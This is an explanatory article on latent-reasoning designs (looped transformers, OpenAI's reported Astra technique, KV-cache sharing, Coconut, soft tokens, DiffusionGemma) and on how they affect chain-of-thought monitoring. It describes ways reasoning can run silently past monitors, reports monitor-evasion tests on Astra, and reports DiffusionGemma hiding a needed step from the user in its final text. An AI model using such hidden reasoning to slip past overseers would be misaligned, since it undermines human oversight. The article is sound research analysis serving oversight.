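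During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws were below the average, but by their formula about one in twenty exceeded 64. The model therefore learned to produce usable output at many different loop counts. To save memory, they sent error signals back through only the last eight loops.

The researchers' first two attempts failed. In the first, the activations became nearly identical at every position, so the model predicted the same thing everywhere. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt succeeded after the researchers changed how the layers rescale their activations and lowered the learning rate.

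### Huginn's scores with one loop and with 32

The finished model can run with any number of loops, so the researchers could test how much the extra ones help. These are its scores on three multiple-choice tests on which guessing gives 25%:

| Loops | Layers run | ARC-Easy (school science) | SciQ (science facts) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
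| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

Most of the gain on the two science tests came in the first eight loops. On a harder set of science questions, the model benefited from more loops when the prompt contained more solved examples. Scores leveled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one, and 32 with 25 to 50.

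Huginn also improved with more loops on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, solving none with one loop and 42% with 32. A version made by averaging parameters from late in training reached 47% with 64 loops, although the averaging may account for some of the difference.

These mathematics scores reflect written as well as silent reasoning, because the prompt contained eight examples with written working and Huginn could write out its own. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found much lower accuracy when instructions suppressed Huginn's written reasoning. So the loops did far more to improve each step of a written solution than to replace written reasoning.

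Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn that passed through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn solved 10% of the GSM8K problems and the single-pass version solved 2%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall, the scores were proportionally closer, at 81% and 73%. This shows that the loops improve performance, but not that they are a good use of computing power, because Huginn ran 132 layers for each token and the single-pass version ran eight.

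Huginn performed well for its number of parameters but needed a lot of computation. It roughly matched the first version of OLMo-7B, an open model with twice as many parameters, on most general tests. Training Huginn took about as much computation per token as training a conventional model with 32 billion parameters.

### From 32 loops to two

Later looped models use far fewer loops. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Loopie, from July 2026, has 20 billion parameters, with about 2 billion active for any one token, and loops twice. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a Chinese open model released the same month, runs its 22 layers twice.

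The main reason is that looping reduces the memory needed for parameters, but not the computation or the memory needed for the KV cache. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, every extra loop is another full pass through the shared layers, and the passes have to happen one after another. Each loop also produces its own keys and values, so a block that loops 32 times normally needs 32 times the KV cache.

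Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop could improve the model slightly but made training slower and less stable. Two loops gave the best trade-off, according to Raschka's account of their report.

*SMELT*, a September 2026 study, is more favourable to looping. It ran the middle half of a model's layers twice, made the layers narrower to keep the total computation about the same, and added alternative sub-networks to restore the number of parameters. Raschka reports that this design needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training computation to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Loopie's developers also present their model as overturning the earlier finding that extra parameters were a better use of computation than extra loops.

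Two loops therefore seem worthwhile in some designs, but the case for dozens is weak. None of these projects tested whether more loops would be worthwhile in a model of Astra's size, and the answer could change if developers found a more efficient way to store the cache or keep training stable. A company might also accept the extra cost if many loops let its model do something competitors' models could not.

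### Thirty-two layers run twice and 64 run once

A model that runs 32 layers twice puts its activations through 64 layers before each token, as an ordinary 64-layer model does. The longest chain of dependent steps is about the same in both, and neither outputs any text partway through. Someone reading the output could not tell which model produced it. Doubling the number of loops has the same effect as doubling the number of layers in the depth formula used earlier.

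The looped model uses the same parameters in both halves, so it has less room to store facts. *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study that Raschka discusses, found that extra loops barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. A looped model should therefore do relatively well on problems that need several steps and relatively badly on those that need a lot of knowledge.

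The bigger difference for supervision is that a company can increase the number of loops after training. New layers in an ordinary model would need training, but the people running Huginn can choose the number of loops each time. Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop by itself once an extra loop hardly changed its predictions. It used about three and a half more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

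Huginn could run 64 loops because its training had included runs that long. A model trained with only two loops might get worse with more. Extra loops would also probably help less than extra layers, since they reuse the same parameters. *Think Fast* estimated that open models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the no-CoT time horizon, but the models also differed in other ways, and the researchers were not confident in the number.

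Looping may also make a model's activations easier to read. If a model has learned to answer after any number of loops, its final layers can turn the state after each loop into a token. A provider could log these tokens and give them to a monitor along with the chain of thought. In an informal experiment with Ouro, the token was the same after every loop in over 95% of cases, so a monitor could focus on the cases where it changed. Many of those changes affected only the phrasing.

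A sequence of single tokens reveals much less than a written explanation. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* read Huginn's states on arithmetic problems as such sequences and found little sign of orderly intermediate results. The model may not have been reasoning step by step, or it may have been doing so in a form the method could not detect.

Geiping and colleagues plotted the states and found that some settled quickly while others, such as the state for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, kept circling. They suggest that the circling may help with arithmetic, as similar patterns do in some ordinary transformers, but they did not test this by intervening in the model.

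### The report about Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that had improved the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth.

Several safety researchers responded within hours. Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had led Redwood's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes Greenblatt as saying that a lack of chains of thought would have greatly undermined that investigation.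 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

Pachocki replied the same day that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The one technical detail he gave was that the "depth of the computation graph" in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 came out in 2023, before reasoning models. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, Astra should still have to write out its working on problems that need long chains of dependent steps.

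Pachocki did not say whether Astra loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the same post.

Much of the concern was about how the technique might be used next. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Greenblatt also worried that companies would scale up the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations, and he hoped that OpenAI would scale it no further.

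Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Such a standard would probably have to limit total depth, because a rule against looping would still allow a company to build a very deep ordinary model.

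Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thinks the alarm was misplaced. Reusing layers adds computation between tokens, as adding layers does, without removing any text. OpenAI's customers have never seen most of its models' reasoning, so little would change for them. Raschka accepts that a looped model might need to write less, but says the same is true of any more capable model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and few people consider Sol dangerously opaque for that reason.

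This is a good answer to the claim that looping hides a chain of thought that would otherwise be visible, but a weaker answer to Shlegeris, because adding loops is much quicker than building a deeper model. That problem is more serious if many loops turn out to be worth the extra compute, but the evidence so far suggests that they usually aren't.

Some of the claimed savings are also doubtful. Kahn writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a far larger saving than the 6.8–18% that *SMELT* found in training. Models such as Nanbeige mainly save the memory needed for parameters.

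### What OpenAI has confirmed

After the release, OpenAI gave more information about Astra's behaviour than about its architecture. It reported in the system card that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. It noted that this finding rested largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Greenblatt was not reassured, and Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that he wrote on the day of the release that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

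Tomek Korbak, first author of the position paper on monitorability, was at OpenAI when Astra came out. In a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Korbak said that the decline in monitorability came from "a jump in intelligence", not from changes to the architecture or from training that put direct pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

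The main claims about Astra therefore have very different support:

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's | OpenAI's system card |
| Architecture changes did not cause that decline | Korbak's stated belief |
| It runs some layers repeatedly | The Information's report, which Pachocki did not deny |
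| It loops three or four times | An outside guess based on Pachocki's statement |
| Its loops share a KV cache | Speculation |

According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would be an admission that Astra loops, but it goes further than what Pachocki wrote. Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that Pachocki's sentence would also fit an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.

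Even if Astra does loop, looping may not be the reason it became harder to monitor, since better pretraining also improves reasoning without a chain of thought. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to publish a comparison of models that differ only in how many times they loop.

### Sharing the KV cache across loops

The number of loops limits silent depth only if information can't pass from a late loop at one token to an early loop at the next. In a standard looped design, each loop has its own part of the KV cache, so loop 5 at a new token reads only what loop 5 computed at earlier tokens. If the model loops ten times per token, a chain of steps can therefore pass through at most ten loops.

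Keeping a separate cache for every loop takes a lot of memory. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn still works with a fixed number of cache slots, which later loops overwrite. With 16 slots, for example, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored.

Now take a model with ten loops and five slots. Loops 5 and 10 use the same slot, so by the end of a token the slot contains the results of loop 10. At the next token, loop 5 reads them. The path runs like this:

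- Token 1, loop 10 → shared slot → token 2, loop 5
- Token 2, loop 5 → five more loops → token 2, loop 10 → shared slot → token 3, loop 5
- Token 3, loop 5 → five more loops → token 3, loop 10 → shared slot → token 4, loop 5

Each new token adds five loops to the longest possible chain. After 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 5,000 loops long, although the model runs at most ten loops at any one token. The intermediate results don't have to appear in the text. The model still has to produce tokens, because each one adds a position where it can compute, but the tokens could be dots.

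In such a model, written tokens would not be the only way back from late layers to early ones, contrary to the position paper's claim. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. They also describe a second shortcut across tokens, in which Huginn starts its loops from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. This saved one or two loops per token on average.

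A model that has a path like this may not use it much. Huginn was not trained with shared slots, and the researchers only checked that sharing them didn't lower its score on a conversation test. It scored 5.86 out of 10 with four slots and 5.63 with the full cache. A conversation test can't show whether a model is passing a long calculation from token to token. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing the cache between their model's two loops. Sharing halved the memory needed, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

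There is no evidence that Astra shares its cache across loops. Pachocki's statement doesn't strictly rule this out, because he didn't say how OpenAI measures depth or whether the figure covers one token or a whole reply. But it would be very misleading if depth could grow with every token. OpenAI could resolve this by saying whether any late loop or layer can pass information to an earlier one except through a written token.

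### LatentMathBench

A programmer who had pointed out the possibility of cache sharing built a test for signs of it. LatentMathBench gives a model a few variables and a list of updates, and asks for the final value of one variable. One example begins with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3. The first update, b = b − d, changes b to 6. The next, d = a + 1, changes d to 9, and b = b − c then changes b to 4. Each update is followed by a comment such as "think: b is now ...", which gives the model extra positions to compute at. The model has to reply with a single number. The programmer checked that OpenAI reported zero reasoning tokens for every reply included in the results.

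A model with a shared cache could in principle handle one update at a time, passing each result to the next comment. An ordinary transformer could not do this indefinitely, because it would run out of layers.

At a 50% success rate, Astra could follow about four times as many updates as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model tested, and seven times as many as GPT-4. The programmer also tried two Claude models, but Anthropic's system blocked the requests.

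The first version of the test allowed shortcuts. On some long problems with one variable, Astra seemed able to predict the result without doing every step. Operations such as division make this easier because they can give the same result for different inputs. If a problem divides by 3 and drops the remainder, 7 and 8 both become 2, so a model that wrongly computed 7 instead of 8 can still get the right answer.

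The programmer therefore added two versions without multiplication or division. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or, a bitwise operation that compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. These operations can produce any value, which removes the most obvious tricks. All the models scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still followed roughly three times as many updates as the others.

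The shortcut from the shell game still works for the swaps, so tripling the number of swaps could require only slightly more depth. The programmer considers the single-variable bitwise version the best test of purely sequential calculation.

Even a large gain on that version would not show how OpenAI built Astra. Earlier models seem to use only part of their available depth, so better training could produce the gain without any new path through the network. Astra may also be better at using the comments as filler, or may have learned to combine several updates at once. Looping without a shared cache could also help. If Pachocki's figure is right, the comparison with GPT-4 shows that depth is a poor guide to what a model can do silently, because Astra handled seven times as many updates in the original test with at most twice the depth.

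A more informative experiment would use problems with no known shortcut and make them progressively longer. An ordinary transformer, or a looped one with separate caches, must start failing once the chain of dependent steps exceeds its depth. A model that could pass results back to earlier loops through a shared cache might solve much longer chains. Astra's success rate falls as the problems get longer, but this fits either design, because a model with a shared cache could also make more mistakes over a longer chain.

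## Passing internal states between steps in Coconut and DiffusionGemma

A looped model normally has to turn its result into a token before its early layers can use it, no matter how many times it runs its layers. Latent reasoning models instead pass activations, or something computed from them, from the end of one step to the start of the next. This lets a chain of computation keep growing without passing through tokens for as long as the model runs.

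*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives two reasons to pass internal states between steps. Lower layers could use results that higher layers computed in earlier steps, instead of recomputing them or doing without. The model could also carry several possible continuations forward instead of committing to the one token it samples.

### How Coconut learns to skip the words

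The best-known design of this kind is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe how they built it at Meta from GPT-2. Let h be the last layer's activations at the current position, and e(x) the embedding of a token x. Then

ordinary model: next input = e(x), where x is the token sampled from h

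Coconut: next input = h

The list h contains as many numbers as an embedding, so it fits into the first layer without any change to the architecture. A special marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to words. The model samples no tokens between the two markers. Hao and colleagues call each list that the model feeds back a "thought". They fixed the number of thoughts in advance, although letting the model decide when to stop worked about as well.

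GPT-2 had never received its own activations as input, so the researchers started from written solutions and replaced them one step at a time. For "What is 17 × 24 + 9?", the training examples would change like this:

- Stage 0: the question, "17 × 24 = 408", "408 + 9 = 417", the answer
- Stage 1: the question, one thought, "408 + 9 = 417", the answer
- Stage 2: the question, two thoughts, the answer

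The training loss covers only the text that comes after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to resemble the step it replaced as long as it helps the model predict that text.

The researchers used six thoughts on school mathematics problems. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so a chain of dependent steps could pass through about 84 layers before the model wrote a word. Each further thought would add 12 layers.

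Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with written reasoning on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles consist of statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus". ProsQA, which the team designed, has more dead ends than ProntoQA.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
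| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training stages, without thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

The thoughts improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but less than written reasoning did. They used about 8 generated tokens per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. The improvement depended on the gradual training. A model trained directly on the final stage solved only 14.4% of the problems, fewer than the model that answered immediately.

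### A search through made-up categories

Coconut had its largest advantage over written reasoning on ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues attribute to a kind of search. In one puzzle, the model has to work out which of two categories Alex belongs to. The statements lead from Alex to four categories (lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus), each of these leads to others, and only some routes reach one of the two categories in the question. A model that reasoned in words reached a dead end and then stated a connection that was not in the puzzle.

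To see what Coconut was doing, the researchers made it switch to words early and recorded the probability it gave each category as the next word. After one thought, the most likely category was "lempus", at 0.33, with the rest spread over other options. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87. Rorpus comes after grimpus, not lempus, so the model had not simply followed its first choice. It answered this puzzle wrongly with one thought and correctly with two.

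Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, in which a program explores all routes one step at a time instead of following a single route to its end. The probabilities fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one. Any language model spreads its probability over several words when it is unsure, and its top choice will change if it works out the answer a little later. Showing that the model is searching would require showing that it needs the thoughts. The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that it does, because the model without any thoughts scored 95.5% on the same puzzles.

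### Cutting the thoughts short and swapping them

For *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut models and models of a related design called CODI, which learns by matching some of its activations to those of a model that reasons in words. They then ended the latent reasoning early and checked whether the answer changed. On both sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of their six latent thoughts to reach the answer they gave after all six. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning.

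Coconut's advantage on ProsQA therefore seems to come from its training. Gradually replacing the written steps teaches the model to solve the puzzle while it reads the question, whereas the model that answers at once was never trained on those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer in all three ways, so that each way benefited from the same examples. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning in these models was at most 0.3 percentage points better than answering at once.

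The results were more mixed in mathematics. Models trained only for latent reasoning did need some of their latent thoughts on GSM8K. But of the four models that could answer in all three ways, only one did much better with latent thoughts than without, by 5.9 points. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, intervened on the thoughts directly in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the reasoning a model had produced for one exam question and gave it to the model as its reasoning for another. If the model relies on that reasoning, its accuracy should fall:

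| Model | Written reasoning, before and after the swap | Coconut, before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders. This is true of these models but is weaker evidence about the design, because the models learned latent reasoning only from ProntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that thoughts are unnecessary. The models may never have needed to learn to use them. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes a similar argument using chess, attributing more to what the model's weights have learned than to its use of thoughts as a scratchpad.

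For supervision, this means that Coconut allows long silent reasoning, but the models tested so far have done little of it. Better training might change that, and the full-bandwidth transformer is an attempt at such training.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut stops producing text while it reasons. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a paper from Microsoft and two universities, describe a model that keeps writing and passes its activations on alongside each token. If h is the last layer's activations at the previous position and e is the embedding of the token just sampled, then

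next input = (A h) ⊙ σ(B e)

A and B are tables of learned numbers, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The token determines how much of each part of the activations gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

Passing internal states between steps goes back at least to the Feedback Transformer of 2020, which was slow to train. An ordinary transformer can learn from every position of a text at once, but with feedback each position needs the finished result from the one before, so the model would have to go through the text token by token. Wang and colleagues approximated this by running the whole text through the model, shifting the results one position to the right, and running the text again with those results as additional input. They did this only in the last quarter of training. When they used at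 most two runs, the model became unstable once the feedback continued for longer than that. Including three runs in just 3% of the batches kept it stable.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. These are the scores after further training to follow instructions:

| Test | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
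|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

The two middle columns show the same model, so the difference between them comes from the feedback. The difference is small but appears on all four tests. Because of the extra runs, training this model took as much compute as training a standard one on 600 billion tokens, which gives it some advantage in the comparison with the 400-billion-token model.

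Before instruction training, feedback often shortened the model's written solutions, as one would expect if the model did some of the reasoning in its activations. The effect was weaker after instruction training or when the prompt contained solved examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to write out every step again. Training the model on its own solutions might keep them short, but the researchers have not tried this.

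Wang and colleagues write that feedback in the full-bandwidth transformer adds no depth as the text grows, whereas Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts the design's hidden depth as growing with every step. Both are right. Feedback does not lengthen the longest possible chain of dependent steps, which grows with every token in an ordinary model too. But in an ordinary model that chain has to pass through the written tokens, whereas in the full-bandwidth transformer it can run entirely through the activations while the written tokens contain something different.

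One experiment suggests that the full-bandwidth transformer made little use of long chains of computation through its feedback path. Its KV cache depends on the activations it fed back, so a provider that has saved only the text must reconstruct them. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the cache for four mathematics solutions, averaging 420 tokens, with a few parallel runs. Three runs reproduced it to within about 1.2%, and the model's preferred next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. In three runs, information can pass through the feedback path only twice in a row. If the model had been using that path to carry a calculation across hundreds of tokens, three runs should not have reproduced the cache so closely.

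This is to be expected, because the model was never trained to use feedback over more than two tokens in a row. Reinforcement learning on complete solutions could reward much longer chains. Wang and colleagues outline ways to do this, but none has been tested.

### Mixed tokens and invented ones

A "soft" token is a compromise between a word and a full set of activations. Suppose a model working on 17 × 24 gives "408" a probability of 0.7 and "418" a probability of 0.3. An ordinary model samples one of them. With soft tokens, the next input is the mixture

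0.7 × e("408") + 0.3 × e("418")

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) uses mixtures of token embeddings during the reasoning and ordinary tokens for the answer, partly because Coconut is hard to apply to larger models. Small models often use the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to write them out, so their final activations resemble embeddings. Models with more than about 7 billion parameters usually have separate tables, which creates a mismatch between final activations and embeddings. A mixture of embeddings avoids this mismatch and requires no training.

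The gains were modest. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 83.8% on four mathematics and science tests with ordinary sampling and 86.3% with soft tokens. Much of the improvement came from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems. On that contest, the model scored 83.3% with soft tokens and 80.0% when it always chose its most probable token, a difference of one problem.

Zhang, He and colleagues argue that a mixture lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) examined the internals of models using soft tokens and found that they mostly rely on the most probable token in the mixture. If so, someone who read only that token at each step would see most of what the model used. Redwood Research still counts every step towards silent depth, because the model never saw such mixtures in human text and could learn to use them in ways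 that no single word reveals. The unfamiliar inputs can also make models repeat themselves, so Zhang, He and colleagues end the reasoning once the model has been confident for several steps in a row. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to soft tokens, describes the same kind of collapse.

Abstract Chain-of-Thought goes back to sampling one token at a time, but the tokens are new symbols with no meaning in any language. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 of them to the vocabularies of open models and let each model write up to 128 symbols before its answer. They first trained the models on sequences containing a question, written reasoning, a string of the new symbols and an answer. The symbols could attend to the written reasoning but the answer could not, so any information from the reasoning that affected the answer had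 to pass through the activations at the symbols. The models then learned to produce the symbols from the question alone. The researchers repeated both steps three times and finished with reinforcement learning.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B trained to reason in invented symbols scored 90.8% with an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671. Shuffling the symbols lowered the score by about eight points. On AIME 2025, a much harder test, the model using symbols averaged 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of these could be invented symbols, so more than 3,300 were ordinary text, which probably included much of its working.

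Under Redwood Research's rule, a string of 128 invented symbols would multiply the silent depth by about 128. But much less information passes between steps than in Coconut. A choice among 64 symbols carries six bits, while a thought in Coconut consists of hundreds of numbers. The provider can also log every symbol and study when the model uses it. Nobody yet knows what the symbols mean, though Ramji and colleagues found that the model came to use a few very often and most rarely, as people do with words.

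### Stored activations and weights that change during use

Some chatbots save written notes about a user and read them back in later conversations. A model could instead save activations, which Redwood Research calls opaque memories. Redwood measures silent depth by the longest chain of memories built on other memories. It considers this design somewhat less worrying than Coconut because the model would read memories only occasionally, so a chain would grow more slowly. But someone reviewing a single conversation might see neither the beginning nor the end of the chain.

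Another way to carry information forward is to change the model's weights, the learned parameters that providers normally keep fixed while it answers. In test-time training, software measures how well the model predicted the text so far and adjusts the weights before the model continues. This small change depends on activations throughout the network and affects the early layers, so it can carry results from late layers back to early ones in the next step without first turning them into a word.

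The simplest version, called dynamic evaluation, dates from 2017 and trains the model to predict the text in front of it. Under Redwood Research's definition, every update made during the model's own reasoning adds depth, but Redwood accepts that a reasonable definition might make an exception for dynamic evaluation. It is more worried about methods such as TTT-E2E, from 2025, in which an outer round of training shapes the model so that its later updates will be useful. This in effect teaches the model what to record in its own weights. Redwood's worry is about what such training might produce, and it expects updates to be much rarer than tokens, which would limit the number of silent steps.

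### Text diffusion

The designs described so far produce text from left to right. A text diffusion model works on a whole block at once. It starts with a block of blanks or random tokens, predicts every position, keeps some of the predictions and repeats the process until the text stops changing. Each round is called a denoising step. Each position can use information from both directions, so the end of a sentence can influence its beginning.

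LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models from 2025, pass only tokens and blanks from one denoising step to the next, and a provider can save every draft. Redwood Research therefore counts only a single step toward such a model's silent depth, however many steps it takes. It also expects the drafts to be considerably harder to follow than a chain of thought, because the model can change any part of the text at any time. It thinks it might therefore be reasonable to adopt a stricter definition.

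*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, describes how Google's DiffusionGemma passes information between denoising steps. The model has 26 billion parameters and writes in blocks of 256 tokens. At each step, it computes probabilities for every position, keeps the tokens predicted with high confidence and replaces the others with random ones. For each position, it also averages all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, which produces the same kind of mixture as a soft token. The next step receives both the tokens and the mixtures.

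A block can take up to 48 steps, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. When a block is finished, the model adds the block's tokens to the prompt and starts the next one without carrying over any mixtures.

The silent depth depends on whether the mixtures count as readable. Using the program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released, Engels and colleagues calculated these upper bounds:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
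|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model that DiffusionGemma adapts | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the mixtures are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

The last figure is based on DiffusionGemma running all 48 steps. The model typically runs fewer, which would make the figure about a third as large. Even then, DiffusionGemma would be roughly nine times as deep as Gemma 4.

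### Are DiffusionGemma's mixtures readable?

Engels and colleagues tested how much the model depends on the mixtures by removing most of the tokens in them. One version kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and another kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Both did as well as the full model on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

Engels and colleagues then examined the remaining tokens on 800 real user prompts. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the first steps, matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text, so these tokens are mostly guesses about that text. When the researchers kept the top eight tokens instead, they could not interpret many of them, particularly in late steps, when the model gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are close to noise. They acknowledge that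 they cannot rule out hidden reasoning in the tokens they could not interpret.

The reduced mixtures still contained the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, and a model could in principle store information in those numbers as well as in the choice of tokens. The experiment did not test whether DiffusionGemma does this, but rounding the probabilities would.

Engels and colleagues also used published tests to measure how well a monitor can infer from a model's output how the model reached it, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed the answer. Monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less. But the responses usually ran over many blocks, and between blocks DiffusionGemma works like an ordinary language model. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how much can happen inside a single block.

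Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before explaining. An ordinary model that obeyed would have to commit to a number before writing the explanation. DiffusionGemma split its probability between a one-digit and a two-digit answer in its early drafts, then settled on 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the explanation, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 is excluded. The final text gives the answer before the explanation, although the model used the explanation to find the answer.

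In another example, the model had to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the numbers that followed, and then replaced it with "Gold". The final text hid this necessary step from the user, but a provider that saves the drafts could still see it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, could not do this task without a chain of thought.

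### Turning latent steps back into words

The same approach, reading activations as if they were about to become tokens, also works on Coconut and CODI in simple cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a problem in which Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they converted a Coconut model's latent steps into tokens, the most probable tokens at three of the steps were, in order, 30 (10 × 3), 40 (5 × 8) and 70 (30 + 40).

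To do this for a whole set of problems, they wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. It looks for each number from a known correct solution among the ten most probable tokens at each step, and requires the inputs to a calculation to appear before its result. When the models answered correctly, the program found a complete solution up to 65–93% of the time. It did so less often when they answered incorrectly.

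With ten tokens listed at every step, some could match the solution by coincidence, and a monitor would not normally know the correct solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that needs no known solution. It proposes a calculation that might explain the tokens, changes the numbers in the question and checks whether the tokens change accordingly. For example, if the question is changed so that each sudoku takes 6 minutes, the 40 should become 48. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could confirm a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This seriously limits the method's use for supervision, because a monitor most needs to understand a model when it is doing something unexpected.

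Even among these small models, some were harder to read than others. In three of the four, ten tokens typically covered at least 90% of the probability at a step, but in the CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B it took about 5,000.

Redwood Research considers work on reading activations worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and predicts that it will become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own conclusions. DiffusionGemma's mixtures are readable partly because they are built from token embeddings, which may not be true of other designs. Extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only results could also make the mixtures harder to read. So far, researchers have succeeded in reading numbers and guesses about the next words, which single tokens can represent. There is less reason to expect a plan to appear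 as a short list of tokens.

### How large the tests have been

| Design | Largest model tested | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 8 billion parameters | Further training of an existing model on logic puzzles |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1 billion | Training from scratch on up to 400 billion tokens |
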